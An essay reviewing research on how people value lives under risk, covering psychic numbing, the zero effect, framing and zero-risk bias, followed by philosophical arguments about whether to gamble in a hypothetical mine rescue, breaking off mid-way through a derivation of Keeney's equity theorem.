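The best-known evidence for numbing comes from three studies by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues. In one, 165 students at the University of Oregon imagined running a charitable foundation. Three medical institutions each wanted $10 million for a new treatment. The diseases they hoped to treat killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people a year. The students wrote down the smallest number of lives each treatment would have to save to deserve the money.

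About 65% of the students required more lives to be saved when the disease was larger. Their median requirement was 9,000 lives for the smallest disease, 60,000 for the middle one and 100,000 for the largest. That is roughly $1,100 a life for the smallest disease and $100 for the largest. Another 28% gave the same number for all three, and their median was only 100 lives.

The same students then ranked the three treatments, this time knowing how many people each would save. The treatment for the disease with the fewest victims would save 10,000 people a year, or two thirds of them, while the treatment for the disease with the most victims would save 20,000, or 7%. More than 60% of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only about 16% ranked them by the proportion. Much of the numbing therefore went away once the students could compare the numbers directly. This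 matters for the mine because anyone choosing between the two plans sees 60 deaths and 100 deaths side by side.

The other two studies concerned Rwandan refugees with cholera. In one, 54 students compared aid programmes with transport and employment projects in their own imaginary country. Two of the aid programmes would each save 4,500 refugees, one in a camp of 11,000 and the other in a camp of 250,000. The students favoured the small-camp programme slightly more. When asked directly, 44% said it was better to save lives in the small camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the large camp.

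In the remaining study, 162 students considered sending a plane that could purify enough water to keep about 1,500 people alive each day. They rated the benefit at 6.46 out of 8 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones, and would have sent the plane to small camps 93% of the time and to large ones 59% of the time. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues left out the 17% of students who thought the plane would save substantially more people in a small camp. They also considered whether students were worried about riots or reinfection in crowded camps, but found little sign of this in the students' answers.

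These studies vary the size of the group, while the rescuers in the mine always face the same 100 people. Students who preferred the small camp may simply have been judging the share of the group saved. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* describes this as a widely replicated tendency: people rate a programme that saves 2 people out of 4 above one that saves 2 out of 112. People sometimes even give up lives for a better proportion. Bartels (2006) found a preference for saving 225 of 300 people over 230 of 920. But judging by shares gives no reason to gamble in the mine, because the sure rescue saves 40% of the miners and the 25% gamble saves 25% on average.

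For the value curve to explain the gamble, lives must count for more as the death toll approaches zero. One comparison in the water study comes closer to testing this. In some scenarios, other aid already met 50% of a small camp's need for clean water, or 93% of a large camp's, and the plane would raise this to 95%. In others, the camp started with only 5% of the water it needed. The students rated the plane's benefit a little higher when the camp started with more water (5.73 against 5.27), but they were about equally willing to send it (77% of the time against 75%). This is fairly weak evidence for the value curve, although none of the scenarios brought the death toll to zero.

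Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization?*, repeated the two refugee studies with 4,799 people in the United States and Britain. They measured the effect of camp size with partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of variation in the answers that camp size explains, leaving out variation explained by other factors. The water study replicated twice, with effects of 0.62 and 0.24, compared with 0.55 in the original. The study with the transport and employment projects gave the opposite result in all three attempts, with people favouring the larger camp. FORRT's *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, an entry in a public atlas of replications, lists the overall outcome as mixed.

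Ziano and colleagues list possible reasons for the reversal, including the way people compared the programmes and a wish to put their own country first. Numbing shows up reliably when people rate each rescue separately, but it can disappear or reverse when the task changes, so it isn't a constant discount that people apply to lives whenever more are at risk.

### When more victims receive less help

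Even on a flattening curve, a thousand deaths feel at least as bad as 999. Slovic argues that such a curve can't explain why the world did so little during the genocide in Rwanda, where 800,000 people died in about 100 days. If it were the whole explanation, the first deaths would have caused a strong reaction that lasted as the toll rose. Slovic therefore proposes that feeling can decline as the number of victims grows, which the essay calls the collapse of compassion. Prospect theory can't account for such a decline, because its value curve never turns back towards zero.

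Much of the evidence comes from studies of donations. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov asked people in Israel to help pay for the treatment of either one sick child or a group of eight. The total needed was about $300,000 in both cases, but people gave much more to the single child. In a later study, Slovic and two colleagues asked Swedish students to donate to Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, to a boy called Moussa, or to both together. The students felt less positive about giving to the pair than to one child, and gave less.

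These experiments build on the identifiable victim effect, people's greater willingness to help a particular person than an anonymous one. Jenni and Loewenstein (1997) considered four possible causes in *Explaining the "Identifiable Victim Effect"*. Small and Loewenstein (2003) explain in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim* that only one received strong support, and it again involved the proportion of a group that is saved. A girl trapped in a well is a group of one, so rescuing her saves the whole group, whereas a safety rule that prevents one death saves a tiny share of the people it covers.

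Small, Loewenstein and Slovic tested the effect in 2007 by letting people donate up to $5 of their earnings from an experiment. Those who read about Rokia gave much more than those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story brought donations down to $1.43, which was not reliably different from the $1.14 people gave after reading the statistics alone.

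That result has not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the study and found no support for the identifiable victim effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness* gives their effect size as 0.000, with a confidence interval that reaches only 0.003. A separate replication of one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments, with about 2,000 Americans, also found no advantage for a single identified victim. These failures don't rule out a decline in feeling in every setting. In *The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues studied the emotional language around more than 100,000 mentions of death in news articles and social media posts, and they present their results as evidence of numbing. But a name and a photograph now look much less dependable for increasing donations than Slovic's essay suggests.

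Even if compassion does collapse, that probably doesn't explain the gamble in the mine. A rescuer whose concern fell as deaths rose would be less troubled by losing 100 miners than by losing 60, and would gamble at almost any odds. Probably few people feel this way when they see both numbers. When Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between helping one of the eight children and helping the other seven, 69% chose the seven. The decline appeared when people saw only one appeal, whereas someone choosing between two rescue plans sees both.

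### Death tolls in the news and in memory

Prospect theory describes people's diminishing sensitivity to deaths but doesn't explain it. In 2009, Christopher Olivola and Namika Sagara proposed that it comes from the death tolls people have heard about. In their account, people have no built-in scale for how bad 100 deaths are, and instead compare the number with the tolls of other deadly events they remember. Their shock depends on how many of those tolls the new one equals or exceeds.

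Suppose a rescuer remembers ten events, which killed 1, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 9, 15, 60 and 500 people. A disaster that kills 10 people is at least as bad as seven of them, so its shock value is 0.7. At 20 deaths, the shock value is 0.8. But 1,000 deaths and 1,010 deaths both exceed everything on the list, so the extra ten make no difference. In the mine, losing 60 people and losing 100 both score 0.9, so the rescuer would take any chance of saving everyone.

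If the rescuer also remembers three events that killed 70, 80 and 95 people, losing 60 miners equals or exceeds nine of the 13 events, while losing all 100 exceeds 12. Losing everyone is now a third worse than losing 60, so the rescuer gambles only if the chance of success is above 25%. Real memories contain many more events, but the example shows how what someone has read could change their choice without changing how much they care about miners.

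This produces diminishing sensitivity in general only if small death tolls are much more common in memory than large ones. *Searching Choices* (Moat, Olivola and colleagues, 2016) describes how Olivola and Sagara tested whether this is so. They collected the death tolls of natural and industrial disasters from 2003 to 2007, and counted headlines in Google's news archive by searching for phrases such as "10 people died" with different numbers. They also asked participants to recall deadly events and estimate how many people had died in each. In all three sets of data, small tolls were far more common than large ones. The news covered large disasters more than their frequency alone would warrant, but not enough to reverse the pattern.

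Olivola and Sagara then tested whether changing the comparisons would change people's reactions. In one experiment, varying the death tolls that participants considered influenced how they perceived other death tolls, as the theory predicts. They also surveyed people in India, Indonesia, Japan and the United States. Olivola reported in the British Academy Review (2010) that sensitivity fell more sharply in Japan and the United States, where disasters with very large death tolls are less common. The four countries differ in many other ways, so the experiment is stronger evidence than the survey.

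If Olivola and Sagara are right, the shape of a person's value curve for deaths depends partly on the news they have followed. Two rescuers at a mine could then disagree about the same gamble because one grew up hearing about larger disasters, even though that has nothing to do with the miners.

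## The pull of an outcome with no deaths

The gamble in the mine offers a chance that nobody dies, which the sure rescue cannot. *Much Ado About Nothing* (Zhang and Slovic, 2017) reports that people strongly prefer options with such a chance, even when the expected death toll is fairly high. The paper calls this the zero effect. A strong enough zero effect could explain why someone would take the gamble at 25%, where it kills 15 more miners on average than the sure rescue. The paper's abstract gives no percentages, and the clearest figures come from an experiment that Slovic published three years earlier with other colleagues.

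### The toxic train

In *Compassion Fade*, Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014) asked 559 University of Oregon students to imagine sitting on a civil defence committee. In the scenario, a derailed train may soon release poisonous gas. Option A gives an even chance of 60 deaths or 40, an average of 50. Option B gives an even chance of 150 deaths or none, an average of 75.

About half of the students who saw this version chose option B, although it kills 25 more people on average. Many explained that they liked the possibility of no deaths. Other students saw versions in which even the better outcome of option B killed one, two or three chemical engineers during the cleanup. The researchers gave the engineers names and showed their photographs.

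| Better outcome of option B | Average deaths under option B | Share choosing option B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 75 | About 50% |
| One named engineer dies | 75.5 | 34% |
| Two named engineers die | 76 | 33% |
| Three named engineers die | 76.5 | 40% |

Adding one engineer's death raised the average toll by half a death, but the share choosing option B fell by about 15 percentage points. A smooth value curve can't easily account for that drop, because under the formulas from the money experiments, the extra death makes option B less than 2% worse.

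Västfjäll and colleagues attribute the drop to the named victim, and one student wrote that "one specific death made it seem all too real." But the first death always came with a name and a face, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing a perfect outcome from the effect of identifying someone. A version with one anonymous death would have helped. Later failures to replicate the identifiable victim effect make the loss of a perfect outcome a somewhat more likely explanation. But some students may also have disliked choosing a plan that put a particular person at risk, since the engineers would be doing dangerous work as part of the committee's plan.

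Even if the zero caused the whole drop, it accounts for only about 15 of the 50 points. A third of the students chose option B when at least one person was certain to die. Some may have answered carelessly, since they took the survey for course credit, and random answers would split evenly between the options. Others may have thought one death was so much better than 40 that it was worth risking 150. The money formulas don't predict this choice, because they favour option A. If people take the probabilities at face value, the curve favours option B with one certain death only if it is much flatter, with an exponent below about 0.58 instead of 0.88.

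### How much a perfect outcome would have to be worth

Simple algebra shows how strong the zero effect has to be to justify a given gamble. Suppose a rescuer counts every death equally but adds a bonus, worth *Z* lives, to any outcome in which nobody dies. In the mine, the sure rescue scores −60 and the 25% gamble scores −75 + 0.25*Z*. The rescuer prefers the gamble if *Z* is more than 60, which means valuing an outcome with no deaths as if it saved more than 60 people beyond those actually rescued.

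The same calculation works for the other experiments in which the gamble leads to more deaths on average than the sure option. These include Tversky and Kahneman's choice between 75 certain deaths and an 80% chance of 100, and Zhou and colleagues' problem about 32 sick children, both discussed earlier.

| Choice | Average deaths, safer option | Average deaths, option that might kill no one | Bonus needed | What people chose |
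|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, sick children | 22 | 24 | 8 lives | Loss wording increased gambling, as it does at break-even odds |
| Tversky and Kahneman, 75 certain deaths | 75 | 80 | 25 lives | Most gambled |
| Västfjäll and colleagues, toxic train | 50 | 75 | 50 lives | About half chose the option that might kill no one |
| The mine at 25% | 60 | 75 | 60 lives | Not an experiment |

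At the break-even chance, any bonus above zero is enough to decide the choice, so the disease problem and its many variants can't show how large the bonus is. The evidence that people will give up lives on average for a chance of a perfect outcome is therefore much more limited than the framing literature as a whole. It is enough to show that many people do so in hypothetical choices, at least under loss wording, but it is weaker on how many lives they would give up. Two of the three experiments in the table involve a small sacrifice, and the toxic train, which involves a large one, has no sure option. Zhang and Slovic's finding that the effect persists at a fairly high expected loss is further evidence that people will make a larger sacrifice.

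The calculation doesn't show that the students would endorse a bonus of 50 lives if asked directly, because it assumes that they considered the averages and judged that something else outweighed them.

### An option that is easy to defend

Zhang and Slovic suggest that the zero effect comes from the prominence effect. When people choose between options that are each better in some respect, they tend to pick the one that is better on whatever seems most important, even if they would rate the two as equally good overall. In *Valuing life*, Slovic (2024) traces the idea to work with Tversky in 1988 and explains it through attention. Weighing conflicting considerations is hard, but if one of them takes up most of a person's attention, the conflict disappears and the decision becomes easy. Slovic compares this to single-issue voters, who choose a candidate based on one issue and overlook the harm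 the candidate's other plans might do them.

In the mine, the rescuers could compare the options by the average number of deaths, the worst possible outcome and whether everyone might survive. The sure rescue is better on the first two counts. But anyone can understand "we tried to get everyone out", whereas to defend the sure rescue, the rescuers would have to explain why they decided to leave 60 people behind. Zhang and Slovic think an option with possibly no deaths is attractive because it is easy to justify.

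That seems plausible before anyone knows the outcome. If the gamble fails, though, the rescuers have to explain to 40 families why they passed up a plan that would certainly have saved 40 people. A rescuer who expected an inquiry might find the sure rescue easier to defend. The explanation also needs an independent way to tell which consideration will be prominent. Slovic uses the same effect to explain why governments have done so little about genocides, arguing that national security was prominent and the lives at risk were not. Both accounts could be right, but if saving lives can dominate one decision and have little effect on another, the theory is hard to test unless researchers measure prominence before people choose.

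The effect should at least be stronger when people choose between options than when they judge each one separately, because judging doesn't force them to settle on one reason. In a Japanese experiment that partly tests this, researchers asked 144 undergraduates how much they would pay for protective actions that would leave 800, 400 or 0 deaths. The students would pay more to go from 400 deaths to none than from 800 to 400, although each step prevents 400 deaths. People therefore seem to place extra value on an outcome with no deaths even when they are setting prices and have no choice to defend. Prominence may contribute to the zero effect, but it probably doesn't fully explain it.

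### Why the effect depends on wording

Zhang and Slovic found the zero effect when they described the outcomes as losses, but not when they described them as lives saved. Saving all 100 miners and having none of them die are the same event, so it is hard to treat the effect as a settled wish that nobody should die.

A likely reason, from fuzzy-trace theory, is that the gamble's "none" is its good outcome under loss wording (none die) and its bad outcome under gain wording (none are saved). DeKay's results show how much people's choices depend on whether the wording mentions that outcome.

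*Explaining Risky Choices with Judgments* (2021) follows up on the zero effect by asking people to rate options instead of choosing between them. People rated a chance of losing nothing well above a chance of gaining nothing. Prospect theory cannot explain this difference, because it assigns both outcomes a value of zero.

The Japanese students valued a perfect outcome more under both wordings, but only their answers under gain wording contradict prospect theory. Under loss wording, the theory already predicts that going from 400 deaths to none will matter more than going from 800 to 400, because its curve is steepest near zero. Under gain wording, it predicts that saving the last 400 people will add less value than saving the 400 before them, yet the students still valued the final step more. A difference in certainty may explain the conflict with Zhang and Slovic's experiments. The actions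 in the Japanese study had certain results, while Zhang and Slovic's options offered only a possibility of no deaths. Perhaps people value a guarantee of no deaths however it is worded, but need the words "no one will die" to be drawn to a mere possibility of it.

### Removing a risk completely

The Japanese study is part of the research on zero-risk bias, which *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) defines as a preference for eliminating a risk completely even when another option would prevent more harm overall. Suppose a town has two polluted wells, one causing 10 deaths a year and the other 50. For the same money, the town can either make the first well safe, preventing 10 deaths a year, or reduce deaths from the second to 30, preventing 20. Someone with zero-risk bias would choose to clean up the first well.

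Zero-risk bias and the zero effect can both lead people to save fewer lives on average for the sake of a zero, but they have opposite effects on risk-taking. A person with zero-risk bias wants to be certain that one danger is gone, while the miners' rescuer who gambles accepts a large danger for the chance that no one dies. Research on zero-risk bias therefore supports the idea that people find zero special, but it doesn't show that they would gamble to reach it.

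Moral dilemmas suggest a limit even to that idea. In *Sensitivity to shifts in probability of harm and benefit in moral dilemmas* (2021), Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues gave each of 1,019 online participants one of eight scenarios about a man called Harry. In four of them, Harry could reduce the risk of death for a group of eight people by 25 percentage points, but only by killing one bystander. Each plan saves two people on average and kills one. Participants rated how confident they were that Harry should carry it out, from −5 (very confident he should not) to 5 (very confident he should).

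If people especially valued eliminating a risk, they should have favoured the plan that cut the group's risk from 25% to zero. They gave it an average of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a cut from 50% to 25% and 0.81 for a cut from 100% to 75%, and they didn't reliably distinguish between any of these reductions. This result counts against a general preference for zero risk. However, Harry's plan always kills the bystander, so it can't produce an outcome with no deaths, and the result has little bearing on the zero effect.

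The other four scenarios are more relevant to the mine. In these, Harry could save two people for certain by adding 25 percentage points to four bystanders' risk of death, which would kill one more of them on average. Support for the plan was 1.55 when the bystanders' risk rose from zero to 25%, 0.89 when it rose from 50% to 75%, and −0.55 when it rose from 75% to 100%. People were particularly unwilling to add the risk when it made the bystanders' deaths certain.

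The same reluctance could make someone gamble in the mine problem even if they have no special attachment to a perfect outcome. The sure rescue makes 60 deaths certain, while the gamble leaves every miner some chance of survival. In the toxic train problem, option A makes at least 40 deaths certain. Most experiments on the zero effect can't separate these motives, because an option that might kill nobody is usually also the one that condemns nobody for sure. The versions with named engineers don't separate them either, because an engineer's certain death both rules out a perfect outcome and condemns someone for sure.

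### Discounting the chance of failure

A rescuer might also take the gamble because they don't quite believe the odds. *Eliciting Public Risk Preferences in Emergency Situations*, a paper in *Decision Analysis*, reports two sets of experiments on this. People asked to choose between ways of rescuing those in danger in hypothetical fires, air crashes and marine accidents tended to choose the risky options.

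Under expected utility theory, that pattern suggests that each further death matters less. If so, people should become less willing to save one more life as the number of people in danger grows. The researchers found no significant decline in that willingness. They then ran a second set of experiments to estimate how participants valued deaths and how they treated probabilities. For most participants, each further death mattered more than the one before, which is the opposite of psychic numbing and would normally make people cautious. But most also treated the chance of a bad outcome, whether small or large, as smaller than it was.

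This differs from the money experiments, in which people exaggerate small chances of a loss and play down only larger ones. It also explains the gamble in the mine differently. A rescuer who counts all deaths equally will take the 25% gamble if they treat the 75% chance of losing everyone as if it were below 60%. If each additional death counts for more than the one before, they have to discount that chance further, to below 54% with an exponent of 1.2, for example.

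Value curves and probability weights are hard to separate, because a flatter curve and a lower weight on disaster both make a gamble look better. Still, the distinction matters to anyone advising the rescuers. Someone who wants to save as many people as possible but treats a 75% chance of failure as 50% is making a mistake by their own standards, and would presumably want to know. More information about the odds won't change the preference of someone who already understands them and still wants the chance of saving everyone.

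### Strangers, friends, family and wine

People also seem readier to gamble with lives than with things. Shimizu and Udagawa, in *Is human life worth peanuts?* (2018), tested this at break-even odds with 1,049 people in Japan. Participants read that a sure plan would save a third of a group of patients, while another plan had a one-third chance of saving them all. The group was 600 people, six people, six friends or a family of six. Participants rated the plans on a six-point scale, which gives these shares preferring the gamble:

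| Patients | Gain wording | Loss wording |
|---|---|---|
| 600 people | 28% | 41% |
| Six people | 37% | 52% |
| Six friends | 39% | 55% |
| A family of six | 42% | 60% |

Participants chose the gamble more often for a family than for six unspecified people, and the difference was statistically significant. The figures for friends fell in between but weren't reliably different from those for strangers. When the outcomes were worded as gains, most people preferred the sure plan even for a family.

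The same participants then answered a similar question about drinks. Under gain wording, 15% preferred to gamble with six bottles of high-quality wine, compared with 28% for six cans of soft drink. People gambled less when the drinks were more valuable, as they usually do with money, whereas the question about people had shown the opposite pattern. Under loss wording, the quality of the drinks made no clear difference. Shimizu and Udagawa suggest that gambling had already reached a ceiling there, but that's hard to accept because fewer than half of the participants gambled. A later experiment with 1,153 people, using unspecified "commodities" of high or low quality, gave mostly inconclusive results.

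Shimizu and Udagawa explain the family result by a wish for equality. The sure plan gives two relatives certain survival and the other four none, while the gamble gives all six the same one-third chance. A wish to avoid losing any of them would explain the result just as well, since someone who can't bear to lose one family member may see saving two of the six as hardly better than saving nobody. The experiment varied who was in danger but not the chance that everyone would survive, so the results can't distinguish these two motives. Both plans also save two people on average, so no participant had to give up any expected lives for a family member's sake.

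### What a captain ought to do

People may prefer a gamble without thinking it is the right thing to do. Yeo asked directly about what is right, in the problem of the captain who reaches 50 people stranded on an island. If the captain chooses the sure rescue, a lottery decides who gets a place.

Only one division of the 98 usable answers, into groups of 22, 36 and 40, fits the test statistic Yeo reported. The sure rescue was the least popular answer, so 22 people (22%) thought the captain had to choose it. Of the two larger groups (37% and 41%), one thought the captain had to gamble and the other would permit either plan, but the statistic doesn't show which was which. At least 37% therefore thought the captain was morally required to gamble, which is a stronger view than liking the idea of saving everyone.

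A version of the problem that involved a harm instead of a rescue gave similar results. Participants imagined that toxic gas threatened 50 people on a factory floor. They could spread the gas among everyone, risking all 50 lives together, or concentrate it on a few people chosen by lottery. The cautious answer was again the least popular, making up roughly a quarter of the 103 usable responses.

These shares could easily be off by about ten points. Many participants also failed the attention check. If other inattentive people passed it by luck, they would make opinion look more evenly divided than it is, because someone who clicks at random chooses each of three answers about a third of the time. This possibility is hard to dismiss, since the answers about the captain weren't significantly different from an even three-way split (*p* = 0.065).

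Yeo then recruited 400 more people for choices affecting only one person, and 189 passed the check. In the rescue version, a bystander finds someone who has swallowed a deadly poison. One antidote is certain to give them nine more years. The other has a 90% chance of giving them ten years, but if it fails they die at once. For a second group, the options were one certain year and a 10% chance of ten. The 97 usable answers divided almost evenly, into groups of 29, 31 and 37. In a matching problem about toxic gas in an office with one person, about half said either option was permissible. Changing the probabilities made no detectable difference in either problem.

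In the antidote case, the sure option avoids an immediate death, so a wish for no deaths favours caution. At least 30% thought the sure antidote was required, compared with 22% for the sure rescue on the island. The difference is in the direction we would expect from the zero effect, but it could be due to chance. Yeo similarly suggests that the answers could be reconciled if people give extra value to a chance of saving everyone but are cautious about risk in general.

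In all of Yeo's problems, the options save the same number of people on average, so participants could require the gamble without asking the captain to give up any expected lives. If the captain instead had to choose between saving 45 people for certain and a 70% chance of saving all 50, gambling would give up ten expected lives. Yeo didn't test this version, which would have shown how many of those who require the gamble think the chance to save everyone is worth that loss.

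## Whether the preference for the gamble can be justified

Anyone who takes the 25% gamble in the mine gives up 15 lives on average for a chance that all 100 miners survive. If they do so only because someone described the plans in terms of deaths, or because they misjudged the odds, they have no reason to stand by the choice. But some philosophers have offered reasons for gambling that don't depend on wording or misjudged odds, and calculating the expected number of lives saved doesn't by itself show that we should choose the plan with the higher number.

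### The case for counting expected lives

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Feeling Moral* makes that case most bluntly. Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, offers a choice between saving 400 people for certain and a 90% chance of saving 500. The gamble is the better bet because it saves 450 people on average. Yudkowsky reports that most people take the certain 400, but that a majority prefer the gamble when the same options are described as 100 certain deaths and a 90% chance that nobody dies. He then imagines a speech by someone who prefers the gamble and insists that everyone should share the risk, and that even a 75% chance would be worth taking. At 75%, the gamble would save 375 people on average, 25 fewer than the sure option. So Yudkowsky's advice to "shut up and multiply" is a criticism of people who follow their feelings towards either option.

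Yudkowsky's argument has two steps. The first is that a life is worth the same however many other people survive, and worth far more than the decision maker's comfort. That rules out gambling just because the rescuers would feel terrible about leaving 60 people behind. The second step, which he mostly takes for granted, is to multiply the number of lives saved by the probability of saving them. Someone can agree that all 100 miners count equally and still ask why an average should guide a choice made only once.

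The usual argument against the gamble is that the sure rescue saves more people in the long run. Few rescuers face many floods, but a country's rescue services might, and the advantage of the sure rescue shows up fairly quickly. Over ten floods, always gambling at 25% saves more people than ten sure rescues only about 8% of the time, and the same number about 15% of the time. Repetition makes a policy's results predictable, but it doesn't determine which result rescuers should want. The argument assumes that the total number of survivors is what matters. If the aim is instead to leave nobody behind, the long run favours the gamble. Over 100 floods, it would save everyone in about 25 mines, while the sure rescue would leave 60 people dead in every mine.

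Joe Carlsmith's *On expected utility, part 2* offers arguments for expected value that don't depend on the choice being repeated many times. Carlsmith defends choosing a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people over the certainty of saving one, but the same reasoning counts against the long shot in the mine. Suppose Bob will live if a fair coin lands heads. It would be no better or worse if he lived on tails instead, because the two are equally likely.

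We can model the 25% gamble as a draw from four numbered balls, where ball 1 saves all 100 miners and the others save nobody. We can move one miner's rescue from ball 1 to ball 2 without making anything worse, and repeat such moves until each ball saves 25 miners. The gamble is now a plan that saves exactly 25 people whichever ball is drawn, and the sure rescue is better because it saves 40.

Every move leaves Bob with a 25% chance of survival, so he has no complaint. The moves only change who survives with him. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the value of saving one person doesn't depend on what happens to the others. Someone who wants all the miners to come out together will reject the first move, because after it no ball saves everyone. So a defender of the gamble has to believe that a rescue is worth more when the others survive too.

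Carlsmith also breaks small probabilities into a series of coin flips, so that a 25% chance becomes two heads in a row. Suppose the rescuers think an even chance of saving 80 people is as good as saving 40 for certain, and would rather save 80 for certain than take an even chance of saving all 100. Then they should choose the sure 40 over a 25% chance of saving all 100, because that gamble gives them an even chance of reaching a second flip that they like less than saving 80 for certain.

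To take the gamble, they have to give up one of those two judgements or the way of combining them. A rescuer who adds a bonus for an outcome with no deaths gives up the second judgement, because any bonus large enough to justify the 25% gamble (one worth more than 60 lives) also makes an even chance of saving everyone better than saving 80 for certain. I expect many people who feel drawn to the gamble in the mine would be reluctant to accept that.

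Counting expected lives has uncomfortable consequences when the chances are tiny and the numbers enormous. But the remedies Kosonen considers for such cases don't justify gambling in the mine. One is to ignore very small probabilities, and 25% isn't very small. Another is to cap the value an outcome can have, which makes additional lives count for less as the value nears the cap and so favours caution.

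### Each miner's own chance of survival

Carlsmith's third argument is from the point of view of the people in danger. A thousand people are drowning. One plan saves a single person chosen at random, which gives each of them a 0.1% chance of living. The other has a 1% chance of saving them all. They would all want the second plan, so Carlsmith asks in what sense choosing the first would help them.

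In the mine case, this argument favours the sure rescue, as long as a lottery decides which 40 miners get out. Each miner then has a 40% chance of survival, compared with 25% under the gamble, so it's hard to say that a rescuer who gambles does so for the miners' sake.

The miners might want something besides their own survival, though. *Rescuing the miners and the babies* (Robeyns, 2014) recounts a dinner-table argument about 100 miners, where one plan certainly saves 50 and another has an even chance of saving them all. The philosopher Robin Celikates thought real miners would choose the sure rescue, because their shared ethos is to save whoever they can. One reader of the post preferred the gamble, on the principle of "all for one and one for all". If all 100 miners understood the odds and still wanted the gamble, the argument from what everyone wants would support it even if its chance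 of success were only 25%. Robeyns also replaces the miners with babies in a burning nursery, who are too young to have a shared ethos. A rescuer can only guess what the babies would want, and the obvious guess is a better chance of survival.

The argument weakens if the rescuers already know who the 40 survivors would be. Suppose 40 miners are in an upper tunnel and 60 in a lower one, and the sure rescue can reach only the upper tunnel.

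| Who | Chance of survival, sure rescue | Chance of survival, 25% gamble | Effect of gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any miner, if a lottery picks the 40 | 40% | 25% | −15 points |
| The 40 in the upper tunnel | 100% | 25% | −75 points |
| The 60 in the lower tunnel | 0% | 25% | +25 points |

The miners no longer all want the same thing. The 60 in the lower tunnel, who are the majority, would ask for the gamble. But it would lower each upper-tunnel miner's chance of survival by three times as much as it would raise each lower-tunnel miner's. On average, 30 more miners would die in the upper tunnel and 15 fewer in the lower.

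Carlsmith doubts that knowing who will be saved should change the decision. Before anyone knows which miners are in which tunnel, each has a 40% chance of being saved under the sure rescue. If the rescuers would switch to the gamble once they found out, each miner's chance would drop to 25%. All the miners would therefore pay to keep the rescuers from finding out, which is an odd consequence for a principle meant to treat them fairly.

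Still, people in the lower tunnel could fairly reply that they are now being asked to accept certain death, which nobody asked of them while a lottery was possible. The philosopher Norman Daniels at first thought there could be no moral reason to favour identified victims over statistical ones, meaning people we can't yet pick out. In *Reasonable Disagreement about Identified vs. Statistical Victims*, he describes how the arguments on both sides persuaded him that reasonable people can disagree about this.

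### Equal chances

Robeyns chose the gamble because it gives every miner the same chance of survival, and so treats them as moral equals. This reason applies only when someone has already fixed who the sure rescue would save. As Yeo notes, a sure rescue with a lottery equalises people's chances just as well as the gamble does. In the mine, the lottery would give each miner a 40% chance of survival instead of 25%.

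When it is already settled who would survive, there is a serious argument that equal chances matter. *In Defence of Pigou–Dalton for Chances* (Stefánsson 2023) discusses a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Annabelle and Beatrice, who are alike in every relevant way and will each die without it. The hospital could give the kidney to Annabelle or toss a coin. Exactly one patient survives either way, but most people think the coin toss is better. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a similar choice to criticise theories based only on final outcomes.

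Stefánsson defends a general principle that would explain the judgement. If we can raise either of two people's chances of survival by the same amount, it is better to help the one whose chance is lower. For example, if Ahmed has a 50% chance of surviving the year and Bogart has a 67% chance, an extra ten percentage points should go to Ahmed.

The main objection is that the coin toss never produces a better outcome than giving the kidney to one patient without a toss, since one patient lives and one dies in either case. A widely accepted rule called state dominance implies that an option can't be better overall if it is no better however things turn out. Stefánsson answers that we should reject this rule for choices that affect several people. Suppose Ann likes taking risks with her own well-being and Bell hates it. One plan gives Ann an even chance of 30 or 70 units of well-being and gives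 Bell 50 for certain, and the other swaps their positions. Both women prefer the first plan. But however the risk turns out, the two plans lead to the same pair of numbers with the names exchanged, so someone who follows state dominance and treats the women alike must be indifferent between the plans. The example is a good reason to doubt the rule, but it doesn't by itself show that equal chances are valuable.

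Stefánsson's principle doesn't settle the choice in the mine either, because it compares equal gains, and the gamble takes 75 percentage points from each person in the upper tunnel to give 25 to each person in the lower one. To favour the gamble, we also need to know how much more a gain matters to someone with a low chance. Suppose we value each miner's chance at its square root, so that the first few points matter most. The sure rescue then scores 40 (40 × √1) and the gamble scores 50 (100 × √0.25). But if a lottery among all 100 miners decides who gets the 40 places, the sure rescue scores 63 (100 × √0.4) and the gamble still scores 50. A rescuer who values chances this way should therefore gamble only if the 40 people are fixed in advance rather than chosen by lottery.

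Fairness can also matter and still be outweighed. In *Kamm on fairness*, Broome (1998) argues that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that we should save the five without tossing it, because the greater good outweighs the unfairness. The coin toss would save three people on average, two fewer than saving the five, to give one person a chance. In the mine, the gamble saves 15 fewer people on average but gives a chance to 60 who would otherwise have none, a loss of a quarter of a life for each of them. Someone could agree with Broome about the five and still think fairness in the mine is worth this smaller loss per person.

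The rescuers could give everyone some chance and lose even fewer lives on average by drawing lots between the two plans, with one chance in five of choosing the gamble. Each miner in the lower tunnel would then have a 5% chance of survival and each miner in the upper tunnel 85%, and the rescue would save 37 people on average. If the aim is only to leave nobody without hope, drawing lots achieves it with an average loss of three lives instead of 15.

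### Keeney's theorem

Keeney proves in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who wants risks to be equal, and who values outcomes only by the number of deaths, must be risk-seeking.

Suppose they face independent risks of death, *a* and *b*. The chance that both die is *ab*. The chance that neither dies is (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 1 − (*a* + *b*) + *ab*. The expected number of deaths is *a* + *b*, so we can keep it fixed while making the risks more equal. Here it is 0.6:

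| Risks | Nobody dies | One person dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 30% and 30% | 49% | 42% | 9% |

For a fixed total, the product *ab* is largest when the risks are equal. So equalising them makes "nobody dies" and "both die" more likely by the same amount, here four points, and "one person dies" less likely by twice as much. If *u*(*k*) is the utility of *k* deaths, the change in expected utility is

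(increase in *ab*) × [*u*(0) + *u*(2) − 2*u*(1)]

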